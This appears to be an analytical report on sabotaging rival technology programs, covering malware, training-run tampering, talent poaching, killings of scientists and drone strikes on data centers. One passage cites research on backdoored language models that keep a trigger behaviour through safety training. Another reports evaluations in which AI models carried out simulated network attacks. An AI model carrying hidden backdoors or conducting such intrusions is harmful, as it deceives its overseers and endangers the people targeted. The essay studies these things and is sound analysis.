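In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of calculations but left the machines intact. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its makers intended to produce the same wrong answers throughout a facility. Symantec's *Fast16* then identified two engineering programs that the malware targeted and concluded that it tampered with simulations of explosions, "almost certainly" to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The physicist Albright believes the target was Iran.

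The fast16 malware made a working design appear to fail. Albright told Zero Day that changing the figures by only 1 to 5 percent could have been enough, and that engineers would probably not have found the results odd. They might have spent months correcting a sound design. Checking the result on another computer would not have helped, because fast16 spread across the network. Its makers added support for different versions of the engineers' software over time, which led Symantec's researchers to suspect that the engineers had blamed the software and kept switching versions.

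Nobody knows how much time Iran lost to the fast16 malware, or whether Iran ever found it. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence believed it resumed in 2005. If the Americans were right, fast16 had little weapons work to delay. Still, this kind of sabotage can stay hidden for years. Outside researchers found a copy in 2019 but could not publicly explain its purpose until 2026, 21 years after it was written.

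### The ByteDance intern

No government has admitted sabotaging a rival's AI training. The best-known case of training sabotage happened inside ByteDance, which confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. The company had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university, according to Fortune (2024).

Social media posts said the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources. The South China Morning Post reported the posts' claims that the interference had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated." It said the intern had affected only a research project in the commercial technology team and had not harmed its products or large language models.

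At $2 an hour for each chip, 8,000 H100s cost about $384,000 a day, so the rumored $20 million loss would mean that all of them did nothing useful for 52 days. Chinese media reported in November 2024 that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which would pay for about three days of that computing. The lower figure is more plausible for a single research project, though a company suing an individual may not ask for everything it lost.

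The posts also alleged that the intern attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless." If so, the team was explaining its attempted repairs to the person causing the damage. TechNode (2024) concluded that technology companies often give interns critical roles and need stronger safeguards. A foreign intelligence service could recruit someone in the same position, and that person would be more patient and better supported.

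### Recovering a training run

Developers of large models have to cope with breakdowns even when nobody attacks them. Meta reported that over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time training. Meta managed this much as Iran kept Natanz running, by expecting breakdowns and repairing them quickly.

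The main safeguard is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to continue training. After a fault, the team replaces the broken machines with spares, loads the latest checkpoint and resumes training. It loses only the work done since that checkpoint and the time spent on repairs. An attack that only stops the run has the same effect as an ordinary fault if the checkpoints survive.

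The loss grows if the latest checkpoints are also damaged. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the team saves a checkpoint every six hours.

| What happens | Training time lost |
|---|---|
| An attack stops the run on day 60 | Up to 6 hours, plus repairs |
| 11.5 percent of the chips fail on the first day, with no spares | 12 days |
| Tampering begins on day 40, and the team discovers it on day 60 | 20 days |
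| The same, but the team has kept only the past week's checkpoints | 60 days |
| The team discovers the tampering after day 90 and cannot tell when it began | 90 days or more |

The 11.5 percent is the share of centrifuges that Natanz lost. If the remaining chips work normally, the 90-day run takes 90/0.885 = 102 days. Discovering the sabotage late delays the run by much more than these 12 days, and so does deleting old checkpoints.

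Keeping old copies of a model from its training run is cheap. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) takes up roughly 14 terabytes, so saving one a day for 90 days requires 1,260 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them all costs about $25,000 a month, while the training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The copies are useful only if an intruder in the training system cannot alter them.

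Abecassis's point that developers would notice tampering during training applies mainly to severe tampering. Mild tampering is harder to detect but does less harm, which is the trade-off Maschmeyer describes. If it slows learning by 5 percent, the 90-day run takes about 95 days (90/0.95).

Some losses, however, don't show up in the training run. Before a large run, researchers compare methods in many smaller experiments. If tampering makes the best method look bad, they drop it and train the large model with a worse one. That run then goes smoothly, so nobody has a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint. Once the team discovers the tampering, it has to decide which of its past conclusions still hold and may have to repeat months of experiments. Fast16 would have done this kind of harm to weapons designers. An AI company has some protection because its rivals publish results, and a method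 that works for them but fails in its own tests should make it suspicious.

A developer could also lose trust in a finished model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly in response to a particular cue, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A company that learns an intruder had access to its training data may therefore be unable to prove that its model is sound, even if the model passes every test. The company could still use the model to write advertisements, but an army might refuse to plan operations with it. The only complete remedy might be to train the model again on data the company trusts, which in the example would take another 90 days.

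Something similar happened to Iran after Stuxnet was discovered. Zero Day reports that engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever equipment failed, so the worm kept slowing their work. A victim can limit these delays by finding out exactly what the intruder changed and when. Detailed records of who altered which data are therefore as important for recovery as spare chips.

### How AI changes the attack and the defense

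Stuxnet took years of work by two of the world's most capable intelligence services. AI could reduce the skilled labor that such an operation needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model performed in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. It failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which involved the kind of computers that control industrial machinery.

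A month later, a newer version of the same model passed the first test in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the first test in 3 of 10. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models exceeded that trend, but the institute could not tell whether progress had become permanently faster, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

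The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models suffered no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters a lot to an attacker who needs several attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten will eventually succeed if it can keep trying. But if half of its failures alert defenders who then shut it out permanently, its overall chance of success, p, satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × p, so p is only about 0.46. The models also started with access to the network, which an attacker would first have to gain.

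The institute also did not measure lasting damage. Its tests ended once the model took over the simulated network, so they don't show how soon an owner would notice, whether the backups would survive or how long work would take to resume. The same intrusion could delay an AI company by six hours or 90 days, depending on its checkpoints. Stuxnet and fast16 depended on knowledge of a particular target, which the tests did little to examine. Their makers had to know which machines or software the Iranians used, and spies may have supplied much of that information.

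Outsiders know little about how well AI companies could resist such an attack. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most of them lax. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would need much more investment over the coming years. That study dealt with theft, but someone who can copy a file from a training system may also be able to change one. Both judgments predate the models that passed the institute's tests in 2026, and the companies have had time to improve their security since.

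The same ability is likely to spread to more states. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute measured the gap for open models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released in early and mid-2025. Lindsay's argument that cyberweapons favor the strong may weaken if a third power can download much of the skill it needs, though that power would still have to gather its own intelligence.

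Defenders can use these models too. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which the institute's engineers had models search its own cloud systems for weaknesses. SentinelOne's researchers spent years trying to work out what fast16 did before succeeding with the help of AI. Faster detection would reduce the damage from hidden sabotage. If the team in the example discovered the tampering on day 42 instead of day 60, it would lose two days of training instead of 20.

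## Taking away a rival's researchers

Saboteurs can ruin an experiment, but the people who designed it can usually run it again. A rival can also target the researchers. Companies hire them away with better offers. Governments have ordered engineers to quit foreign jobs, driven out scientists they distrusted and killed those working for an enemy. Unless they are killed, the researchers can still work, sometimes for the other side.

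### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and helped lead development of its FinFET process, which makes transistors with a raised fin to reduce current leakage. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after failing to get the job of running all its research. He joined Samsung in July 2011.

Samsung had its 14-nanometer FinFET chips on the market in early 2015, about half a year before TSMC's equivalent, and won some of the orders for the A9, the processor in that year's iPhones. Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled in August that Liang had given Samsung trade secrets. The secrets let Samsung copy TSMC's process, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business*. Samsung was not a defendant and, according to MacTech (2015), declined to comment.

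TSMC lost the lead for one generation of chips and some of Apple's business for one year. In 2016 it was the only manufacturer of the next iPhone processor, and its revenue grew by more than 10 percent in both years. Most of the engineers who had developed the process with Liang were still at TSMC. The court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) explains that the court also barred him from disclosing information about TSMC's research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit more of them. The ruling came too late to protect the process because Samsung was already selling the chips.

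In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was then making 28-nanometer chips. It began producing 14-nanometer chips in late 2019. In a letter of December 2020, Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had gone from 28 to 7 nanometers in about three years, and that most companies would need ten. He was threatening to resign at the time, so he had reason to stress his achievements. But SMIC made the 7-nanometer processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Samsung suffered no obvious setback when Liang left, and announced its own 7-nanometer production a year later.

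Liang doesn't seem to have narrowed SMIC's lag behind TSMC, which was about four years at 28 nanometers, four at 14 and five at 7. He may still have made a big difference, because each generation is harder than the last and SMIC could not buy EUV machines. Without him it might have stopped at 14 nanometers, as some larger chipmakers did.

### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta began recruiting from its rivals after its Llama 4 model disappointed users in April 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI and put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. In late June it hired four OpenAI researchers: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren (Fortune, 2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told his staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something."

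The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a little over nine months after those hires. Fortune (2026) reports that in Meta's own tests the model competed with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not beat them overall. *Life After Llama* reports a similar result from an independent test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Muse Spark scored 39.9 percent, compared with 41.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 44.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Meta had therefore mostly caught up in under a year, though it also had thousands of other staff and one of the world's largest stocks of chips.

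OpenAI had no visible delay. It released GPT-5 about six weeks after the four researchers left, and its models were still slightly ahead of Meta's the following spring. The Decoder (2025) reported that two researchers returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, and that a longtime Meta manager of generative AI was also leaving for OpenAI. The main cost to OpenAI was probably the higher pay it needed to offer everyone else.

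A small company suffered more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The Next Web (2026) reports that by the following April, five of its original team had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. The company had lost most of the people its investors had backed, but all nine still worked for American AI companies, so the United States had lost none of them.

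### Why hiring differs from a shot

Hiring a rival's employee can speed up the hiring company as well as slow down the rival. The gain is often larger than the loss, because the recruit's former colleagues still have the knowledge the recruit brings. Samsung gained a generation of chip technology from Liang and his colleagues' work, while TSMC still had that technology.

Hiring away a rival's researchers also changes the position of a third program. Suppose a leader is eight months ahead of one rival and ten months ahead of another. If the nearer rival hires a team from the leader, and the move sets the leader back one month and advances the nearer rival by four, the nearer rival is then three months behind the leader. The other rival is now nine months behind the leader instead of ten, but six months behind the nearer rival instead of two.

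If the nearer rival had instead sabotaged the leader's computers and caused the same one-month delay, both followers would have gained a month on the leader and faced the volunteer's dilemma over which of them should attack. Hiring the leader's researchers largely avoids this dilemma because the company that pays them keeps most of the benefit.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States once gave up a leading scientist to China, which had not tried to hire him. Qian Xuesen arrived from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military on rockets. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance on suspicion that he had been a Communist. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, reportedly said he would rather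 shoot Qian than let him leave.

The United States let him go in 1955, during talks in which China released captured American airmen. A year later he was running China's new missile research academy. China first flew a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, then a missile of its own design in 1964, and launched its first satellite in 1970.

China also had help from the Soviet Union, which supplied missiles to copy and engineers to explain them until it withdrew the engineers in August 1960. But Qian could organize a research program and teach people who had never worked on a missile, and those people could carry on after the Soviet engineers left. China would probably have built missiles without him, but later.

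Qian's departure in 1955 barely affected the American program, which had not used him for five years. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the first American satellite in 1958. The harm to the United States came from what Qian built in China. Kimball later called expelling him "the stupidest thing this country ever did."

### Americans in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States used the law to take people away from Chinese chipmakers. Along with its controls on chips and machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. The rule covered processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, DRAM at 18 nanometers or below, and NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers. It applied even if the person worked in China for a Chinese company and used no American equipment.

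American toolmakers immediately withdrew their engineers from YMTC, the flash memory maker, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They could apply for a license, change jobs or give up their American status. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen for years, but by 2025 its annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen.

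Nobody has measured how long the loss of these people delayed China, because the bans on machines began at the same time. YMTC's later rise to third place in the world suggests that it replaced its American staff or managed without them. Those who left had spent years training Chinese colleagues. The rule does not stop Chinese companies from recruiting engineers in Taiwan, South Korea or Europe who have no American status. Former ASML engineers helped build China's lithography prototype.

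### Keeping researchers at home

China is trying to keep its own researchers from leaving. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some top staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide whom to restrict based on a person's perceived importance to the country as well as rank.

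The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that officials then extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. A researcher who must leave family behind to travel has a strong reason to return. Separate rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow the government to bar citizens from leaving if it considers them a threat to national technology security, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026).

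One reason for the government's concern was Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and China ordered Meta to undo the purchase. While investigating, the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China.

Travel limits make it harder for a foreign company to hire people in China, but they may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home. A young engineer who expects to need permission to travel later may decide to leave now. How much this matters depends on how many Chinese researchers go abroad and how many return.

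### Where AI researchers train and work

The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Three years earlier, 59 percent had worked in the United States and 11 percent in China, so the American lead was shrinking quickly even before China restricted travel.

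Many Chinese researchers who move to the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading ones who worked there in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still did. An American policy that made them leave could repeat the mistake with Qian on a larger scale.

DeepSeek shows how much China can do without researchers who have ties to the United States. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) reports that only 24 percent of the people behind the company's first five papers had such ties. Their update for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers 356 contributors to seven papers. Of the 271 whose careers are known, 145 (53.5 percent) have worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share among all 356 is between 41 and 65 percent.

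Foreign experience seems more common among DeepSeek's leading researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 contributors with an American affiliation are also the most cited. The United States might therefore have weakened DeepSeek by persuading more of them to stay, but it could not have taken away most of the staff.

Johnston and Zegart also found that about 70 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their study looked only at people who worked on a Chinese company's models, so 70 percent is not the return rate for all Chinese researchers abroad. The Carnegie figure has the opposite bias, because it started with people already established in the United States.

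### Killing Iran's nuclear scientists

In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a weapons program. Iranian scientists have been among the most frequent targets since 1950. Jordan and Whitlark count ten killed between 2007 and the June 2025 war, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six linked to weapons work. Most died between 2010 and 2012. In November 2020 a remotely controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons program.

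These attacks did not stop the program and may have pushed it forward. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy agency the next year. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament ordered the agency to enrich uranium to 20 percent, far above its previous level. William Tobey had concluded in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* that such killings might delay a program but would not halt it, and could provoke retaliation.

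When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it tried to kill many of the leading nuclear scientists at once. It killed nine of the ten most senior in their homes on the first night and the tenth a few hours later, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. Estimates of the number of scientists killed during the war range from 11 to 20. The Institute's list of 19 dead includes one scientist's wife and an AI expert who may have died only because a neighboring building exploded.

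The Israeli military named 11 of the dead as senior nuclear scientists. Their average age was 60, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's bomb-design program, which ended in 2003. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive and warned other scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. The Institute therefore expects recovery to be much harder than after the earlier killings. An Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could take over, but the president of the university that lost five scientists admitted that restoring their expertise would take time.

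Other analysts also expect a delay. Al Majalla estimates the setback in years but says Iran has surviving scientists, universities to train new ones and possible help from Russia. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* says Iran could replace the dead over time. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* rates Iran's nuclear knowledge as "disrupted" but several of its main plants as destroyed.

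Israel and the United States killed more scientists in the war of 2026, including people well below the top. *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (Iran International, 2026) reports that in June David Albright, the Institute's founder, said Iran could once have built a bomb within months but would now need at least a year even to attempt one. The political scientist Nicole Grajewski estimated one to two years in Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war* (2026). Both estimates include the effects of bombing, so the killings account for only part of the delay.

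Grajewski also thinks Iran knows enough to make a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. At least six of the 11 senior scientists specialized in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, which matters for a more compact bomb that squeezes its core. A gun-type bomb needs more uranium and is hard to fit on a missile, but it relies much less on that expertise. A program that loses specialists can sometimes choose a cruder design that does not need them.

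Iran could still retaliate. Two days after the first killings, one of its missiles hit Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science and wrecked dozens of laboratories.

### When a small team is a chokepoint

The best argument for targeting scientists is that documents cannot replace them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied knowledge that people learn by doing and pass on by working together. They argued that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, later designers would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

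Suppose ten people know how to do something that no document explains. Each can teach one newcomer in two years, and the newcomer can then teach others, so the number of experts can double every two years. If an attacker kills one expert a year, the survivors can easily train replacements. If the attacker kills five at once, the team needs two years to recover. If only one survives, it needs 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years. If nobody survives, the program has to work out the method again.

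Losing the same number of experts does much more damage if they die together, before they can train anyone else. Israel's earlier killings of Iranian scientists left Iran time between attacks, but those of June 2025 did not. Even then, Iran still had other scientists with some of the same knowledge.

A small team is a chokepoint only if nobody outside it can do the work, the rest of the program can't proceed without it, and relearning the work takes longer than the program can wait. Jinhua was in this position when American engineers left before finishing its factory. TSMC was not, because many others understood the process Liang had worked on. Large programs usually spread their knowledge across many people. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed several thousand staff.

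AI developers write down more of their methods than bomb designers do, since the code that trains a model is a detailed record. They also publish papers, change jobs often and study each other's models. Losing a team could still set a company back months if only that team knew why a new method worked and how to fix it when it failed. The loss would be most serious soon after the team discovered the method, before it had taught anyone else.

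## Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026

A data center is far easier to find than the few engineers who understand a new method. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Hyperscale providers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out computing on a global scale.

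Iran was retaliating for the bombing campaign that the United States and Israel had begun in February, not trying to hold back anyone's AI program. It fired at Gulf states that host American forces, and its Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon ran work for the US military there. An American defense contractor said the government keeps sensitive workloads in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data. The known victims were mostly local: three large Emirati banks, a ride and delivery company, and payment firms. The strikes are nonetheless the best evidence so far about attacks on data centers, which are step four of the MAIM ladder.

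### How Amazon lost two regions

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides its data centers into 39 regions. Each region has at least three availability zones within 100 kilometers of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power, cooling and network connections, so that a fire in one zone should not affect the others. A region can keep running if it loses one zone, but Amazon did not design it to withstand losing two. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told AP that losing several data centers in the same zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

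In the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones on the same day. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck a data center and started a fire. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the backup generators. Amazon later reported structural damage, and water damage from fighting the fires. The third zone kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two.

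Bahrain at first lost only one zone, when a nearby explosion cut its power. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other countries. MongoDB, a database company that uses Amazon's machines, logged what happened next in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On March 25 it still listed one impaired zone in Bahrain. A day later, customers could no longer modify their databases there, and by April 1 the databases had stopped working. Liu and Eadicicco (2026), in *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*, also reported new disruption in late March, although Amazon dates the second zone's failure to April. The Revolutionary Guard claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

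Amazon's repair forecasts grew longer as the weeks passed. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the early notices, and *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes an internal message. *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reports the spring forecast, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports the autumn forecast.

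| Date in 2026 | What Amazon expected |
|---|---|
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| Early April (internal) | Two zones unavailable "for an extended period" |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | News on the UAE "in the coming months," and on Bahrain in early 2027 |

The September notice on the UAE was apparently still posted on October 20, according to a copy in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. The notice also lists the third Emirati zone, which ran normally in March, among those Amazon was trying to recover. By early December, nine months after the strikes, Amazon had apparently not announced that either region was working normally again.

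Even with engineers on the spot, Amazon gave an estimate of "at least a day", which was accurate but gave no idea how long the disruption would last. A rival trying to judge how much time a strike had gained would have known less than Amazon, and public records could have misled it. Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, when the whole region was down. MongoDB labeled its own incident resolved on September 3, but said in the same post that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page.

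### Buildings, service and data

Most customers got their service back without waiting for Amazon to rebuild the damaged sites. While some Amazon teams worked on those sites, others changed the software to run on the remaining machines. They began with S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, because many other Amazon services depend on them. Customers could also use a backup to restart in another region. MongoDB told customers who already had copies running in several regions that they might notice little or nothing. AP described the disruption as localized and limited, unlike earlier software failures at Amazon that had spread around the world.

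In September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Many had relied on copies in a second zone of the same region, which is normally enough.

Most customers moved out of Bahrain after the first zone failed and before the second did, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. They had about four weeks. Once the second zone was down, nobody could copy anything out, and Amazon eventually ran out of ways to recover what remained. If both zones had failed on March 1, many more customers would probably have lost their data. An attacker who wants to destroy information therefore does better to hit every copy at once than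 one by one.

An AI developer could lose its model weights the same way, but it would have little excuse, because storing checkpoints in another country is cheap.

The buildings have taken the longest, and Amazon has had little reason to hurry. It told employees to give both regions a lower priority, according to the internal message that Kantrowitz saw. The war was still unresolved in the autumn. American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island on November 2, and officials warned allies to prepare for more, according to Gulf News' *US/Israel-Iran War* (2026). New machines in Bahrain might be hit before they had earned back their cost. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), so it could put the machines somewhere safer.

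The same strike therefore delayed some parties much more than others. Bahrain has lost its Amazon region for at least eight months. A customer with good backups may have lost a few days, while one without them has lost its data permanently. Amazon's progress in cloud computing or AI has probably barely slowed.

### Building in the Gulf after the strikes

Before the war, Gulf governments attracted AI companies with cheap energy, land and a reputation for safety. Iran has since tried to scare the companies away. In late March the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 possible targets, including American technology companies and G42, the UAE's leading AI firm. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that assisted Iran's enemies.

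The threats have not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on major AI projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. Some projects are late, partly because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has held up supplies and partly because data center builders everywhere are competing for the same equipment. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

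American policy has also encouraged building in the UAE. In July the United States let G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies bring advanced chips into the country without individual export licenses, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or the Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. If a strike destroyed their chips after that, G42 and Core42 might need the US government's permission to replace them.

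Projects already under way are a poor guide to the effect on new ones, because their owners have spent much of the money. Tahir Gok, a data center consultant in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several international developers' boards had become more cautious about further investment. He also warned against blaming everything on the war, because investors also want to know whether the Gulf has enough customers.

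OpenAI's plans illustrate this uncertainty. In September a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), reported that OpenAI had still not signed its data center lease in Abu Dhabi. Fear of another attack is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI was also trying to raise a huge amount of money and might have delayed anyway. It continues to do business there. On November 2 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one to supply AI to the state oil company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Those agreements expose OpenAI to much smaller losses from a drone strike than a building full of chips would.

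The clearest change is to the design of the UAE's largest project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose construction G42 is leading. The campus was planned for a single site of 26 square kilometers, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the country will now probably spread most of it across several locations. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is going ahead on the original site with added protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost.

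### Why a training site is a different target

Amazon's Gulf data centers ran websites, apps and databases for many customers. A bank that loses its servers there can restart its website on a modest number of ordinary servers in Frankfurt. Training one of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, is harder to move because it is a single job running on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A company that loses its training site needs another with enough connected chips, and such sites are seldom idle.

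Training sites are also getting larger. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating AI data centers, at about 946 megawatts. Stargate UAE would be slightly larger when finished. The *Journal* noted that the size of AI sites makes them easier targets than ordinary data centers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" and that anyone can find them on Google Maps. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE's location, which was not public at the time. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked during the war.

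A few sites can hold a large part of the compute that a country or company uses. For example, an attacker could disable most of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese companies by striking the three sites in Johor. Because Johor is in Malaysia, the Malaysian government would have its own reasons to object.

Even a loss on that scale need not set a growing company back for long. Suppose a company's compute doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it while new chips keep arriving on schedule. The company regains its old total after log₂(1.5) = 0.58 years, or seven months, even if it never rebuilds the site. Two years after the attack, it has 3.5 times its original compute instead of four times. It reaches four times about log₂(4.5/4) = 0.17 years late, or two months.

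This calculation treats all chips as interchangeable, which is too favorable to the company. If the lost half was one large cluster and the surviving half is small clusters in many cities, the company may be unable to train its next model on what it has left. The calculation is also too favorable if the attack destroys the factories or power equipment that the new deliveries depend on.

### Training in several places

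A company can reduce that risk by spreading a training run over several sites. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the training data, and then all the groups combine their changes to the model before the next step. Distant sites must therefore exchange huge amounts of data at every step, and the slowest connection holds up the whole run.

Google nevertheless reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft connected new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same training jobs. Both companies own private fiber networks that smaller developers would have trouble matching.

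Another approach is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each of eight groups of chips take 500 training steps before combining results. The resulting language model performed as well as one trained in the usual way, with about 500 times less communication. Training also continued to work when groups dropped out, as they would in a strike. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the result only suggests that a frontier developer could do the same.

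Dividing a run among sites can greatly reduce the damage from one strike. Suppose a 90-day run uses four equal sites, and one burns down on day 30. The remaining work would have taken four sites 60 days but will take three sites 80, so the run finishes 20 days late. If the whole run were on one site, the fire would stop it until the company found or built another.

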